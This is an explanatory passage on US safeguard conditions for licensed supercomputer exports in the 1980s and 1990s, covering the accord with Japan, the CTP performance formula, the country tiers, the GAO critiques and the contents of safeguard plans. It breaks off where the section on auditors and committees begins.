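# Safeguard conditions on licensed supercomputer exports in the 1980s and 1990s

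## Why supercomputer exports were licensed, and who decided

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States let some foreign buyers have a supercomputer only if they accepted supervision of how they used it. For most sensitive goods, officials either refused the sale or allowed it without further checks. For a small number of very fast computers, they allowed the sale but required the buyer to guard the machine, restrict who used it and let others check the work. Governments that export AI chips today face much the same choice if they want to permit some uses but not others.

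### One machine for weather and warheads

A supercomputer of the mid-1980s was a single large machine built for scientific arithmetic. Much of its speed came from vector processing, in which one instruction applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers; an ordinary computer of the time needed a separate instruction for each number. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, puts the supercomputers of those years in the low hundreds of MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, a calculated peak speed), compared with 6,000 to 12,000 for new desktop computers in 2004.

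Few firms made supercomputers. Cray Research of Minneapolis led the field. Control Data, from the same city, sold a rival line and set up ETA Systems to build the next one. IBM added vector hardware to its mainframes, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC built supercomputers in Japan. There were also few buyers. *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified file of secret State Department papers, counts 109 supercomputers of US origin worldwide, excluding those of the Defense Department. Of these, 65 were in the United States, with 29 at government installations, 30 with private owners and six at universities. The other 44 were abroad.

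The civil and military uses of supercomputers overlapped because they relied on much of the same mathematics. A weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the pressure, temperature and wind speed for each, and repeatedly calculates from the neighbouring cells how those values will change over the next few minutes. The same method can model airflow over a wing or the shock wave that squeezes the core of a nuclear warhead, since metal under that pressure flows like a liquid. Code-breaking is a different kind of problem, but it also requires a huge number of simple operations to be done quickly. Goods with both civil and military uses are called "dual-use", and supercomputers were an especially clear example.

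Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, tried to rank supercomputer uses by military importance in *High-Performance Computing* (1994). They placed drug design and astronomy at the harmless end, weather prediction and oil exploration in the middle, and submarine tracking and cryptography, which had little civil value, at the military end. They acknowledged that any such ranking was problematic because it was difficult to monitor programs closely, or to tell one application from another, while the machine was running them.

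Commentators disagreed about how much a supercomputer would help a weapons programme. An opinion article against looser controls, Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), listed the relevant calculations: the implosion, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction, fusion in a hydrogen bomb, the thrust of a solid-fuel rocket, and the heat on a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. McLoughlin and Fergusson were more sceptical, pointing out that the designers of the first atomic weapons had slide rules and that a simulated explosion depends on data from real ones. On that reasoning, a supercomputer would most help a state that had already tested a device, by letting it make smaller warheads, run fewer tests and hide its progress.

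### Who reviewed an application

The Commerce Department issued the licences under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and, for anything that might help to make a nuclear explosive, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A validated licence was permission for one named export, which the government granted after reviewing an application. A general licence was a standing permission in the regulations that let any exporter who met its terms ship goods without applying. Because general licences required no application, officials could attach conditions to an individual export only when it needed a validated licence.

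Reviewers wanted to know who would operate the computer (the end user) and for what (the end use). They worried mainly about diversion, which means moving an exported item to a user or use other than the one declared, as when a weather office lends its computer to a missile bureau. In an unlicensed sale, by contrast, the seller ships without a legally required licence, and the sale remains unlicensed even if the buyer never moves the computer. A safeguard plan is the document in which the buyer accepts a licence's security and use conditions.

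*Controlling Exports of Dual-Use, Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, describes how applications were reviewed. Commerce screened them first. About once a week, a technical officer from the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, visited to review those that might raise a nuclear concern and approved most of them immediately. The officer kept some for study and sent a few to a laboratory such as Lawrence Livermore. The hardest cases went to the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination, which included Commerce, Energy, the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The subgroup met roughly every three weeks and considered the buyer country's record on nuclear weapons, intelligence reports, the end user's existing equipment, and whether another country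 would sell the same thing. Commerce had always followed the subgroup's advice, though it was not required to.

| Stage, calendar year 1982 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Energy's technical officer reviewed | 2,102 |
| Energy kept for further study | 789 |
| Energy sent to national laboratories | 328 |
| Subgroup reviewed | 79 |
| Subgroup approved without an end-use promise | 25 |
| Subgroup approved with an end-use promise | 26 |
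| Subgroup denied | 27 |

One more case was pending or withdrawn. These GAO figures cover all nuclear-related dual-use equipment, not just supercomputers. In the most sensitive cases (the last three rows), the agencies' decisions split almost evenly among approval, denial and conditional approval.

If the subgroup could not agree, the rules sent the case to higher levels and ultimately to the President. However, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) reported that Commerce had approved some applications it should have shown to Energy, and that Energy had forwarded to the subgroup only about a quarter of the applications it received for end users of nuclear concern. Energy defended this by saying that most of those items had little technical significance. Representatives of Defense and the arms control agency disagreed about a number of them and complained that they lacked consistent access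 to the files.

The agencies' positions also changed over time. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported in January 1987 that an academy panel, which included a former Defense Secretary, wanted to end the Defense Department's "de facto veto" over technology sales. Eight years later, according to the Yomiuri Shimbun article, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were pressing to free supercomputers from export controls, while the Energy Department and the arms control agency resisted.

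A second layer of control outside Washington was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949 and based in Paris. Its members kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies and other Communist states, and could block one another's exports. Odessey (1995), in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, a US Information Agency report, counted 17 members when CoCom ended in March 1994: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to testimony in *Reauthorization of the Export Administration Act* (1994), CoCom also helped somewhat to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, especially in the years before other controls existed. But its targets were Communist governments, so the sale of a Cray to India or Israel fell outside its purpose.

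### Why officials preferred a condition to a refusal

In 1985, US policy was to refuse supercomputer exports to the Communist countries on CoCom's list, including China. Conditions applied to sales to other countries that raised concerns, and the argument for them was largely about foreign competition. US officials told GAO in 1983 that they would rather see an American firm sell with some restriction on end use than a foreign firm sell the equivalent with none. But they sometimes refused a sale simply to maintain US leadership on non-proliferation, even if other countries might supply the equivalent, and they refused certain items critical to weapons work no matter what the buyer promised.

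At that time the usual condition was an assurance, a written promise, often from the buyer's foreign ministry, that no one would use the item for nuclear explosives or pass it on without American consent. But of the thousands of dual-use licences that Commerce approved in 1981 and 1982, only 43 carried a promise between governments, and most of those were for computers. State Department officials said that the promise had some force because a buyer who broke it could lose access to later equipment and spare parts.

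Assurances were poorly suited to supercomputers for two reasons. The State Department accepted them only for equipment not much more powerful than what the importing country could already get, and a supercomputer was often a large step up. GAO also reported in 1994 that the US government did not systematically verify assurances, partly because it regarded them as commitments between states. The only available method was post-shipment verification, a visit by US officials after delivery, but officials did not use these visits to check compliance with assurances.

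A safeguard plan required monitoring as well as a promise about how the computer would be used. The reasoning appears in the State Department papers of August 1985, which deal with Soviet-bloc and Chinese scientists who used supercomputers inside the United States, some of them for hundreds of hours. Officials broadly agreed that a visitor would be unlikely to run military work if he had reason to think someone was monitoring it. Without monitoring, he might take the risk for a calculation that no lesser machine could do. This was a judgement, and the papers cite no case in which monitoring had caught or deterred anyone. It also assumes that monitors can recognise a weapons calculation, which Goodman and colleagues doubted.

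### The arrangement with Japan

Safeguard conditions subjected the buyer to delays and put guards and outsiders in its computer room. A buyer who could get a similar machine without these conditions would do so, and the first supplier would lose both the sale and the ability to supervise the machine's use. The United States therefore needed the Japanese government's cooperation in the mid-1980s, when American officials regarded Japan as the only other country that made supercomputers. Some of the best American supercomputers also contained chips that only Japan made, according to a National Academies study.

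On 16 March 1984 a senior interagency group in Washington decided to seek an agreement with Japan. Japan accepted, and both countries began to include a clause in foreign sales that barred nationals of countries on CoCom's list from access to the supercomputers. West Germany also took part in the regime, whose existence Washington kept classified. Japan enforced the restriction actively and had refused three dozen visa applications because of it by August 1985. The United States had no such rule for machines on its own soil, and when asked why, its negotiators could say only that they were reviewing the matter.

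William Schneider, the Under Secretary of State who ran the group, called its members together on 12 August 1985 to close that gap. Most agencies supported a strict ban on access to government-owned machines. The Energy Department and the White House science office held out because, they said, they had not been briefed on the threat and the facts were not well developed. According to the options paper for the meeting, if a milder rule let these nationals readily get indirect access to machines in the United States, Washington could no longer insist on full restrictions in sales abroad.

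McLoughlin and Fergusson date the agreement to 1984 and list changes in 1986, when the two governments settled their ground rules, and again in 1990 and 1994. They describe it as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation. That description fits the agreement's later years better than its first ones, because all three goals in the 1985 papers concern Communist countries and their nationals, not the spread of nuclear weapons to new states.

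In November 1990 President Bush called for better multilateral controls. On 7 June 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced the result of talks with Japan. The two governments defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS. They would simplify procedures for many friendly countries, an important concession to the makers, since most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. They would require strict safeguards against misuse for sales to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and might still refuse such sales. Each government would consult the other before every sale to one of these countries.

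The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* presented the accompanying safeguards, including constant monitoring by security staff and inspection of programs, as new restrictions. Fitzwater, however, described them as procedures that the two countries had applied "in recent years". His account is probably more accurate, given the secret clause of the 1980s. The change was that exporters would now be able to read the terms, which Commerce was to publish in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette.

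Prior consultation gave each government a chance to object before the other undercut it. It worked best while there were only two suppliers and their interests were similar, and both conditions were already changing. Fitzwater's statement expressed the hope of bringing in several European countries with "emerging supercomputer suppliers". Washington and Tokyo then disagreed over the speed threshold. When the United States raised it on its own in 1993, Japan protested and followed only part of the way. Odessey reported that American industry officials suspected Japan of stalling to shield its manufacturers from stronger US competitors. In July 1995 the State Department proposed ending the accord unless Japan accepted a higher threshold, according to a memorandum obtained by the Yomiuri Shimbun. The two governments settled in December, on terms that US officials declined to explain.

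## How a computer's speed decided whether a licence was needed

From 1991, whether an exporter had to apply for a validated licence depended on the buyer's country and the computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

In the 1980s there was no published speed threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of the controls, recounts that Washington and Tokyo first used a list naming the ten or so fastest machines. Commerce applied the controls to a new machine if it exceeded 100 Mflops (million floating-point operations per second, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). It dealt informally with the few manufacturers, who came to regard its decisions as arbitrary. After Congress demanded a published definition in 1988, Commerce proposed a threshold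 of 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds, 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, each with its own level of safeguards. Neither proposal became final. CoCom adopted CTP in June 1990, and the United States and Japan used the new unit when they agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS a year later.

### The formula

Exporters calculated CTP from the maker's specifications, without having to run a program on the machine. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the method in three steps.

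The exporter first calculates the rate, R, of each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor. A unit that takes t microseconds to add two floating-point numbers can do 1/t million additions per second. The exporter makes the same calculation for multiplication and uses the higher figure. For a unit that handles only fixed-point numbers, such as integers, the exporter divides the result by three, giving 1/(3t).

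The next step adjusts the rate for word length, the number of bits in each number that the unit processes:

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

For a 64-bit unit, L is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so its full rate counts. L is 2/3 for a 32-bit unit and 1/2 for a 16-bit unit. Multiplying R by L gives the element's theoretical performance, TP.

Finally the exporter adds the elements together, starting with the fastest. That one counts in full, and each of the others counts at a weight, C, which depends on how closely the elements are connected:

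CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each element after the first that shares memory has a weight of 0.75. A 64-bit processor with a single computing element that completes 400 million floating-point operations per second rates 400 MTOPS, and each additional identical processor that shares its memory adds 0.75 × 400 = 300 MTOPS.

| Processors sharing memory | Calculation | CTP in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
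| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 + 3 × 300 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 400 + 5 × 300 | 1,900 |
| 7 | 400 + 6 × 300 | 2,200 |
| 8 | 400 + 7 × 300 | 2,500 |

If the same processor could add and multiply in one clock cycle, the exporter had to count it as two elements, so a single chip would have a rating of 700.

Large parallel machines often give each processor its own memory. In these machines, the weight given to each additional processor falls as the machine grows: 0.75 up to the 32nd, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. A machine with 256 of the 400-MTOPS processors and fast links between them is therefore rated at 51,940 MTOPS, about half the plain total of 102,400. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second reduce the weights further, but for processors this fast the reduction starts only at the thirteenth.

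The rules did not combine the speeds of computers that communicated only over a local area network. Eight workstations of 400 MTOPS on an office network were legally eight separate computers, while eight of the same processors in one cabinet made a single computer of 2,500 MTOPS. A user could still split some calculations among the workstations. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that a higher CTP meant greater raw speed but did not show how fast a given machine would run a given program.

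The table also shows why upgrades were a problem. Under a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, an exporter could ship the six-processor machine without a licence, but a seventh processor would take it over the limit. Some manufacturers designed their machines so that customers could add processors without the seller's help or knowledge. The 1996 rules barred exporters from using a general licence for parts they knew would take a computer past the limit, but a seller who did not know could not comply. When GAO asked, the agencies produced no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine in this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because the seller might have no record of such an upgrade. GAO recommended that the government study two remedies: judging each machine by its largest possible configuration, or physically modifying machines so that buyers could not expand them.

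### From 195 MTOPS to four tiers of countries

Commerce published the CTP formula and the 195-MTOPS definition of a supercomputer in February 1992. Three months later it sorted countries into five levels of safeguards, which ranged from no safeguards on trade between the United States and Japan to generally refusing licences for countries such as Iran.

The limit was soon out of date. By early 1993, makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, found that their products counted as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company was already building workstations that exceeded it.

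US and Japanese negotiators met in October 1993 and by December had agreed on a new supercomputer limit of 1,500 MTOPS. Commerce wrote that figure into its regulations in February 1994, according to Goodman and colleagues, and GAO also gives 1,500 as the level in force before 1996. Some accounts give the new limit as 2,000, which was an American proposal that a committee of federal departments published in September 1993. Although the supercomputer limit changed by agreement, the United States acted partly on its own in 1993 when it loosened the rules for slower computers, up to the old boundary of 195 MTOPS.

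In October 1995 Clinton announced a larger reform, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put into effect on 22 January 1996. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules and placed every country in one of four "computer tiers".

| Tier | Examples | Speed above which a sale needed a licence | How officials treated applications |
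|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit | None needed |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approved |
| 3 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work; 7,000 for all others | Case by case for military and weapons-related buyers; generally approved for others |
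| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Any speed, except that for Sudan and Syria the requirement began at 6 MTOPS | Generally refused |

In Tier 3, the need for a licence now depended on the buyer as well as the machine's speed. The Bureau gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which an exporter could send to a civilian buyer in India under a general licence but needed a validated licence to send to an Indian missile laboratory. Exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had, and officials and people in the industry told GAO that firms often lacked the information to do so, especially in China. Congress partly reversed this arrangement in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3.

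The change reduced the number of sales that officials reviewed. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms shipped 77 such computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not account for the whole decline, but the choice of threshold still affected how many machines were supervised.

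### When a threshold is defensible

The 1996 reform drew heavily on the Stanford study, which Commerce and the Defense Department had sponsored. Its lead author, Seymour Goodman, had also worked on the 1994 attempt to rank supercomputer uses by military importance. He and his co-authors had about three months, from late April to late July 1995, to determine whether a sensible limit still existed and, if so, where it should lie.

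Goodman and colleagues argued that speed controls depend on three premises. First, some problems of great importance to national security must require fast computers because slower ones solve them badly or not at all. Second, some countries of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to use the results. Third, the machines must have features that make them practical to control. The first two premises are both needed to give a government a reason for controls, and the third gives it the means. They thought all three had held during the Cold War, and they knew of few cases from that period in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a fast Western computer.

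They then used the premises to derive numbers. The lower bound of a defensible limit was the speed below which governments could no longer control the spread of computers with the resources they could realistically commit. A filing-cabinet-sized machine sold by the thousand through dealers is much harder to track than a custom-built Cray. The estimate was based on size, price, numbers made, ease of upgrading and sales channels, and on the assumption that a new model would take up to two years to spread through the market. Two years was the assumed maximum partly because customers then began to replace their machines, and the makers might lose track of the old ones. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

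The upper bound came from military uses, identified through interviews with specialists and Defense Department data on about 700 applications. One group of research and design tasks began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, at about 10,000, consisted of military operations such as detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. A limit above 7,000 would have allowed computers capable of the first group's tasks to be exported without a licence. A defensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between 5,000 and 7,000, and a cautious government would choose the bottom of that range.

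That range was already narrowing. The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At that rate, the bound would overtake the design tasks within about two years and the military operations soon afterwards. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months. There had not been time for a full survey, so it offered only as a conjecture that most national security applications either could already run on uncontrollable machines or would do so before 2000. It also questioned whether CTP was the right measure, since some military systems depended more on communication between computers than on the speed of any one of them.

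The limits of January 1996 closely resemble these figures. The Bureau of Export Administration justified the 7,000 MTOPS limit by saying that such computers would be widely available within two years, and the 10,000 limit by saying that many strategic applications began at that level. So for civilian buyers in Tier 3, the government chose the top of the Stanford range, the less cautious end. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers is harder to explain, because if machines of 4,000 MTOPS were beyond control, a military buyer could get one regardless of the limit. Officials could not tell GAO how they had arrived at 2,000 or produce a document that explained it.

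### What the government had not established

GAO examined the decision in two reports published on the same day in September 1998 and found little evidence to support the numbers. In the report on the decision itself, GAO objected that the Stanford study gave no data showing that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also said the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate that cost.

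GAO also objected to the study's handling of the second premise, that countries of concern could make military use of the machines. Commerce and Defense had asked for an assessment of this, but the study described only American uses. Goodman said this was because the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data, which the study had recommended it start doing. The government raised the limits anyway. A former Defense official told GAO that his department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials had instead assigned countries to tiers by six criteria, including weapons programmes, export control systems and relations with the United States. Although those criteria can help rank countries by risk, they cannot show what a particular country would do with 3,000 MTOPS that it could not do with 1,500.

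The companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), examined whether Tier 3 countries could get fast computers without buying them from the United States. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to Tier 3, and the third supplied figures that GAO could not use. One German firm had made a few such sales. US officials believed that India's domestically built Param computers ran at about 2,000 MTOPS and that Russia had never built anything faster. China had built machines of about 2,500 MTOPS and claimed one of 13,000, which officials could not confirm. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

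Commerce replied that GAO was applying a "Cold War concept" to a global market, and the two sides were answering different questions. GAO asked whether foreign manufacturers would supply what American ones might not. Goodman and colleagues were mainly concerned with American machines escaping control through dealers and second-hand sales, which can happen even if every foreign manufacturer refuses to sell. GAO's market survey therefore does not refute them. GAO's complaint about missing evidence is stronger, because Commerce also claimed that computing power was secondary in many military applications but offered little support. When GAO asked for the research behind this claim, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study.

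For nuclear weapons, better evidence arrived two and a half years after the reform. In December 1997 a House committee told the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risk of selling Tier 3 countries computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Energy finished its study in June 1998. According to GAO's summary, the benefit of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. Energy's conclusions differed by country:

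- China stood to gain most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests.
- India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their explosions of May 1998 had given them data.
- Russia had tested so much that it would gain less, though such computers could increase its confidence in its existing stockpile.
- A country at the start of a weapons programme would probably build simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate.

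The computers judged useful to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes, at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, were slower than any that Goodman and colleagues thought could be controlled even in 1995. If both judgements were right, no speed threshold in 1998 could have kept those computers from the two programmes, although a stricter one might have made them take longer to obtain and cost more. The same comparison cannot be made for other weapons, because Defense had not finished its part of the work by September 1998 and officials could not tell GAO how specific countries would use fast computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological or conventional arms.

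### A Cray for a closed site in Israel

A sale to Israel's Ministry of Defense shows how a change in the threshold could affect a single machine. The account comes from *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, an article in the Risk Report, the newsletter of an advocacy group called the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. The ministry wanted a Cray of 2,625 MTOPS for a secret site, and a Cray official said it would make and break codes there. In October 1995 experts from five agencies voted against the sale. They worried that the Israelis might use the machine to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and no American could enter the site, which the Cray official called a "black hole", to check.

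The sale then went ahead. According to the Risk Report, the new policy no longer classed machines below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers or required a security plan for them, so officials could approve this one even though US staff would never see it.

The published rule supports this account only in part. Israel was in Tier 3, where the Bureau of Export Administration still required a licence for any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, and the 7,000 limit applied to civilian buyers. The Cray therefore still needed a licence. But the Bureau had removed the supercomputer category and made safeguard conditions discretionary, so officials could license the machine without them. The rest of the story, including the vote and the reasons for it, depends on unnamed American officials and the unnamed Cray employee. The Risk Report adds that the US Defense Department was providing money for the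 purchase, so relations with an ally may explain the approval just as well as the new rule does.

If the account is broadly right, the reform removed the obstacle but not the problem that had led the experts to vote no, which was that nobody could verify how the computer was used. Officials can use a speed limit to decide which sales to examine, but they cannot tell from a computer's speed whether anyone will be able to supervise it.

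Israel also wanted two upgrades, each of which would have crossed a limit. One would have raised the speed of a Digital Equipment Corporation computer from 1,335 to 2,596 MTOPS for use at the same secret site. The other would have raised the speed of a Cray that served Israeli universities from 5,225 to 10,425 MTOPS. Officials had approved both original machines after disputes between agencies, and each upgrade would have nearly doubled the approved speed.

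### Later increases and the end of CTP

The limits continued to rise. In 2000, the government replaced the separate civilian and military limits for Tier 3 with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2000). It had set two limits because it thought eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, but the agencies no longer believed this. From March 2002, exporters could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without an individual licence (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002).

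| Date | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan as the definition of a supercomputer |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | US proposal only |
| December 1993 | 1,500 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan; in US rules from February 1994 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, military and civilian buyers |
| January 1996 | 10,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
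| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Ceiling for exports under a standing exception |
| December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS | Level on the control list itself |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New formula |

The last two MTOPS entries repeat a number because the rules contained two kinds of limit. The control list set the speed at which a computer became a controlled item, which was 260 MTOPS until 1998, then 2,000, and 6,500 by October 2001. Exporters could often ship faster computers without applying for a licence, up to a higher ceiling that depended on the country. The control-list level rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, according to the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) from the export office, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security. Most sales below that speed needed neither a licence nor an exception.

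The government had trouble keeping its own rules current. One section on the handling of applications still contained a figure of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s, which officials had overlooked during several increases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains this oversight. That rule abolished CTP on 24 April 2006.

By then the formula no longer singled out the machines that concerned officials. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could now do very quickly for sound and video, and so overstated their scientific speed by as much as a factor of two. It arguably underrated vector supercomputers. Since 1999 specialists had suggested alternatives, from counting processors to measuring memory and the links between processors, but these were hard to define or required more confidential data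 from manufacturers.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3, which are rough estimates of how much of its peak speed each type reaches on real programs. A vector machine reached the new limit of 0.75 at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose 0.75 partly because China had already built clusters of ordinary computers that ranked among the fastest in the world. *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on how to measure computing performance, treats both formulas as attempts to correct a count of operations that no longer allows fair comparison.

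After the formula changed in April 2006, an exporter applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country still had to include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user.

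## The safeguard plan and the people who enforced it

Most of a safeguard plan dealt with who guarded the computer, issued passwords, repaired the hardware, and checked the others' work. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration published a list of 36 conditions that officials could choose from when writing a plan. The list, in section 776.10(h) of the regulations, starts with the security of the shipment and ends with the staff the seller might have to keep at the site.

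### From the list to a signed plan

Officials from several agencies reviewed the licence application. The Bureau then told the exporter which of the 36 conditions would apply to the licence, and the exporter had to submit a plan in which the buyer agreed to meet them. The buyer signed the plan, and the export control authorities of the buyer's country certified it.

Officials chose the conditions case by case, so the list shows the most a buyer could face, and a particular buyer may have accepted far fewer. The choice later became routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which dates from the early 2000s, reports that about 90 percent of licences for Tier 3 countries carried the same standard plan.

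In 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration prescribed the wording of the foreign government's certificate. The foreign agency certified that the buyer "has declared" that it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and would follow the safeguards, but did not vouch that this declaration was true. The agency also promised to tell the US government of any evidence, such as a transfer of ownership, that the safeguards might be at risk. US officials could ask for further assurances in individual cases.

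By the early 2000s the Bureau of Industry and Security usually wanted a government certificate only if the buyer was a university or a military body in Tier 3, or if the computer was particularly fast. In those cases the buyer took the signed plan to the responsible agency in its own country, which certified it and gave it to an official at the US Embassy, who forwarded it to Washington. The exporter could find the right agency and explain the procedure to it, but could not handle the document. The guidance gives no reason for this, but presumably officials did not want a firm that was waiting for a large sale to handle the document the sale depended on.

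### Which conditions were older than 1996

The 1996 list had a predecessor in section 776.11, a separate section on supercomputers that the Bureau deleted in the same rule. A paper that Goodman and colleagues wrote with Russian specialists for a December 1992 meeting cited a "Supercomputer Safeguards Plan" in paragraph (f)(4) of that section. The features it described reappear in the 1996 list, including strict password control, daily inspection of usage logs and a ban on connections to outside networks. An error in the 1996 text also suggests that its drafters were adapting an older one. A condition for universities refers readers to condition 28 for details of the supervising committees, but those details are in condition 30, perhaps because someone inserted two conditions and didn't update the cross-reference.

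The White House (1991) had promised to publish the safeguards, so the plan must have entered the regulations between Fitzwater's statement in June 1991 and the December 1992 meeting. It was most likely added in May 1992, along with the five levels of safeguards.

The conditions that date from the 1980s are harder to identify, although Fitzwater's statement implied that there were some. Besides constant monitoring and program inspections, the Los Angeles Times listed audits of the computer's activities and limits on who could use it and what types of program they could run. All of these are in the 1996 list.

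One condition, the ban on access by certain nationals, clearly goes back to the mid-1980s, when the United States and Japan first applied it to nationals of the countries on CoCom's list. The 1996 version applied to nationals of Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The rest of the wording may have changed by 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS, announced that officials would revise the safeguards for certain countries after finishing negotiations with Japan. The 1996 text is therefore weak evidence that a buyer in 1987 had accepted, say, a quarterly audit.

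### Who worked in the computer room

The buyer had to station security personnel at the site. They protected the building, arranged round-the-clock supervision and decided who could use the computer. They also opened accounts, assigned passwords and inspected the usage logs every day. If they found a program suspicious, they could stop it mid-run and examine its output.

The exporter's representatives guided this work. They had to be present when the buyer's security personnel opened an account, assigned a password, took a random sample of data, generated the daily logs or approved a program for regular use.

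On paper the representatives were mostly advisers. The list gave security personnel the power to suspend a run under the representatives' guidance, but did not cover disagreements between the two groups. The representatives' own power was technical, since they installed the password system and nobody else could be trained to change it. One of their colleagues also sat on the committee that approved every account.

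How much time the seller's staff spent on site depended on which conditions officials chose. One condition allowed the exporter either to station representatives at the site or to make them "readily available". Another required the company to keep staff there for a specified period to help manage, operate and safeguard the computer. A third provided for a remote connection through which the company could inspect work in progress and audit completed jobs, either in addition to keeping staff on site or instead of it. A buyer could therefore have had Americans in the building every day while another with an identical machine had only occasional visitors and a data link.

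Both groups had to report monthly on how the computer had been used and whether the safeguards were working. The list does not specify who received these reports.

### Repairs, spare parts and source code

Under the fullest version of a safeguard plan, the buyer could not keep the computer running without the exporter. The exporter performed all maintenance. It kept as few spare parts as possible at the site, in an area open only to its representatives, who had to account for every part. The exporter could not send the buyer any technology for developing or producing the computer. If the US government blocked the next shipment of parts, the buyer could keep using the computer only until a part failed that the remaining spares could not replace.

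The representatives also had sole access to the operating system's source code, the human-readable text of the software that runs the machine. The operating system enforced the passwords and generated the usage logs, so anyone who could rewrite it could have run a forbidden job and erased the traces. Goodman and colleagues also saw guarding source code as a way to stop others from building an equivalent machine. Software is easy to copy but very hard to adapt to different hardware without the source code, so their paper called source code perhaps the most controllable part of a parallel computer.

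Control over parts was more effective for some machines than for others. Goodman and colleagues explained that customised components came in small quantities and had few substitutes, while manufacturers made ordinary microprocessors by the hundred thousand and sold them in many countries outside CoCom. A Cray owner had only one source for most of the parts that might fail, but the owner of a parallel machine built from commercial chips could buy many replacements elsewhere.

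Makers were moving towards commercial chips in the early 1990s, which reduced this leverage but did not remove it. Intel's iPSC/860 used ordinary processors, memory and disks, but special chips carried the messages between processors. According to Goodman and colleagues, its hardware was also "all but useless" without Intel's own system software.

### Auditors and committees

The list added several layers of checking above the staff in the computer room. If officials imposed every condition, the buyer faced this schedule:

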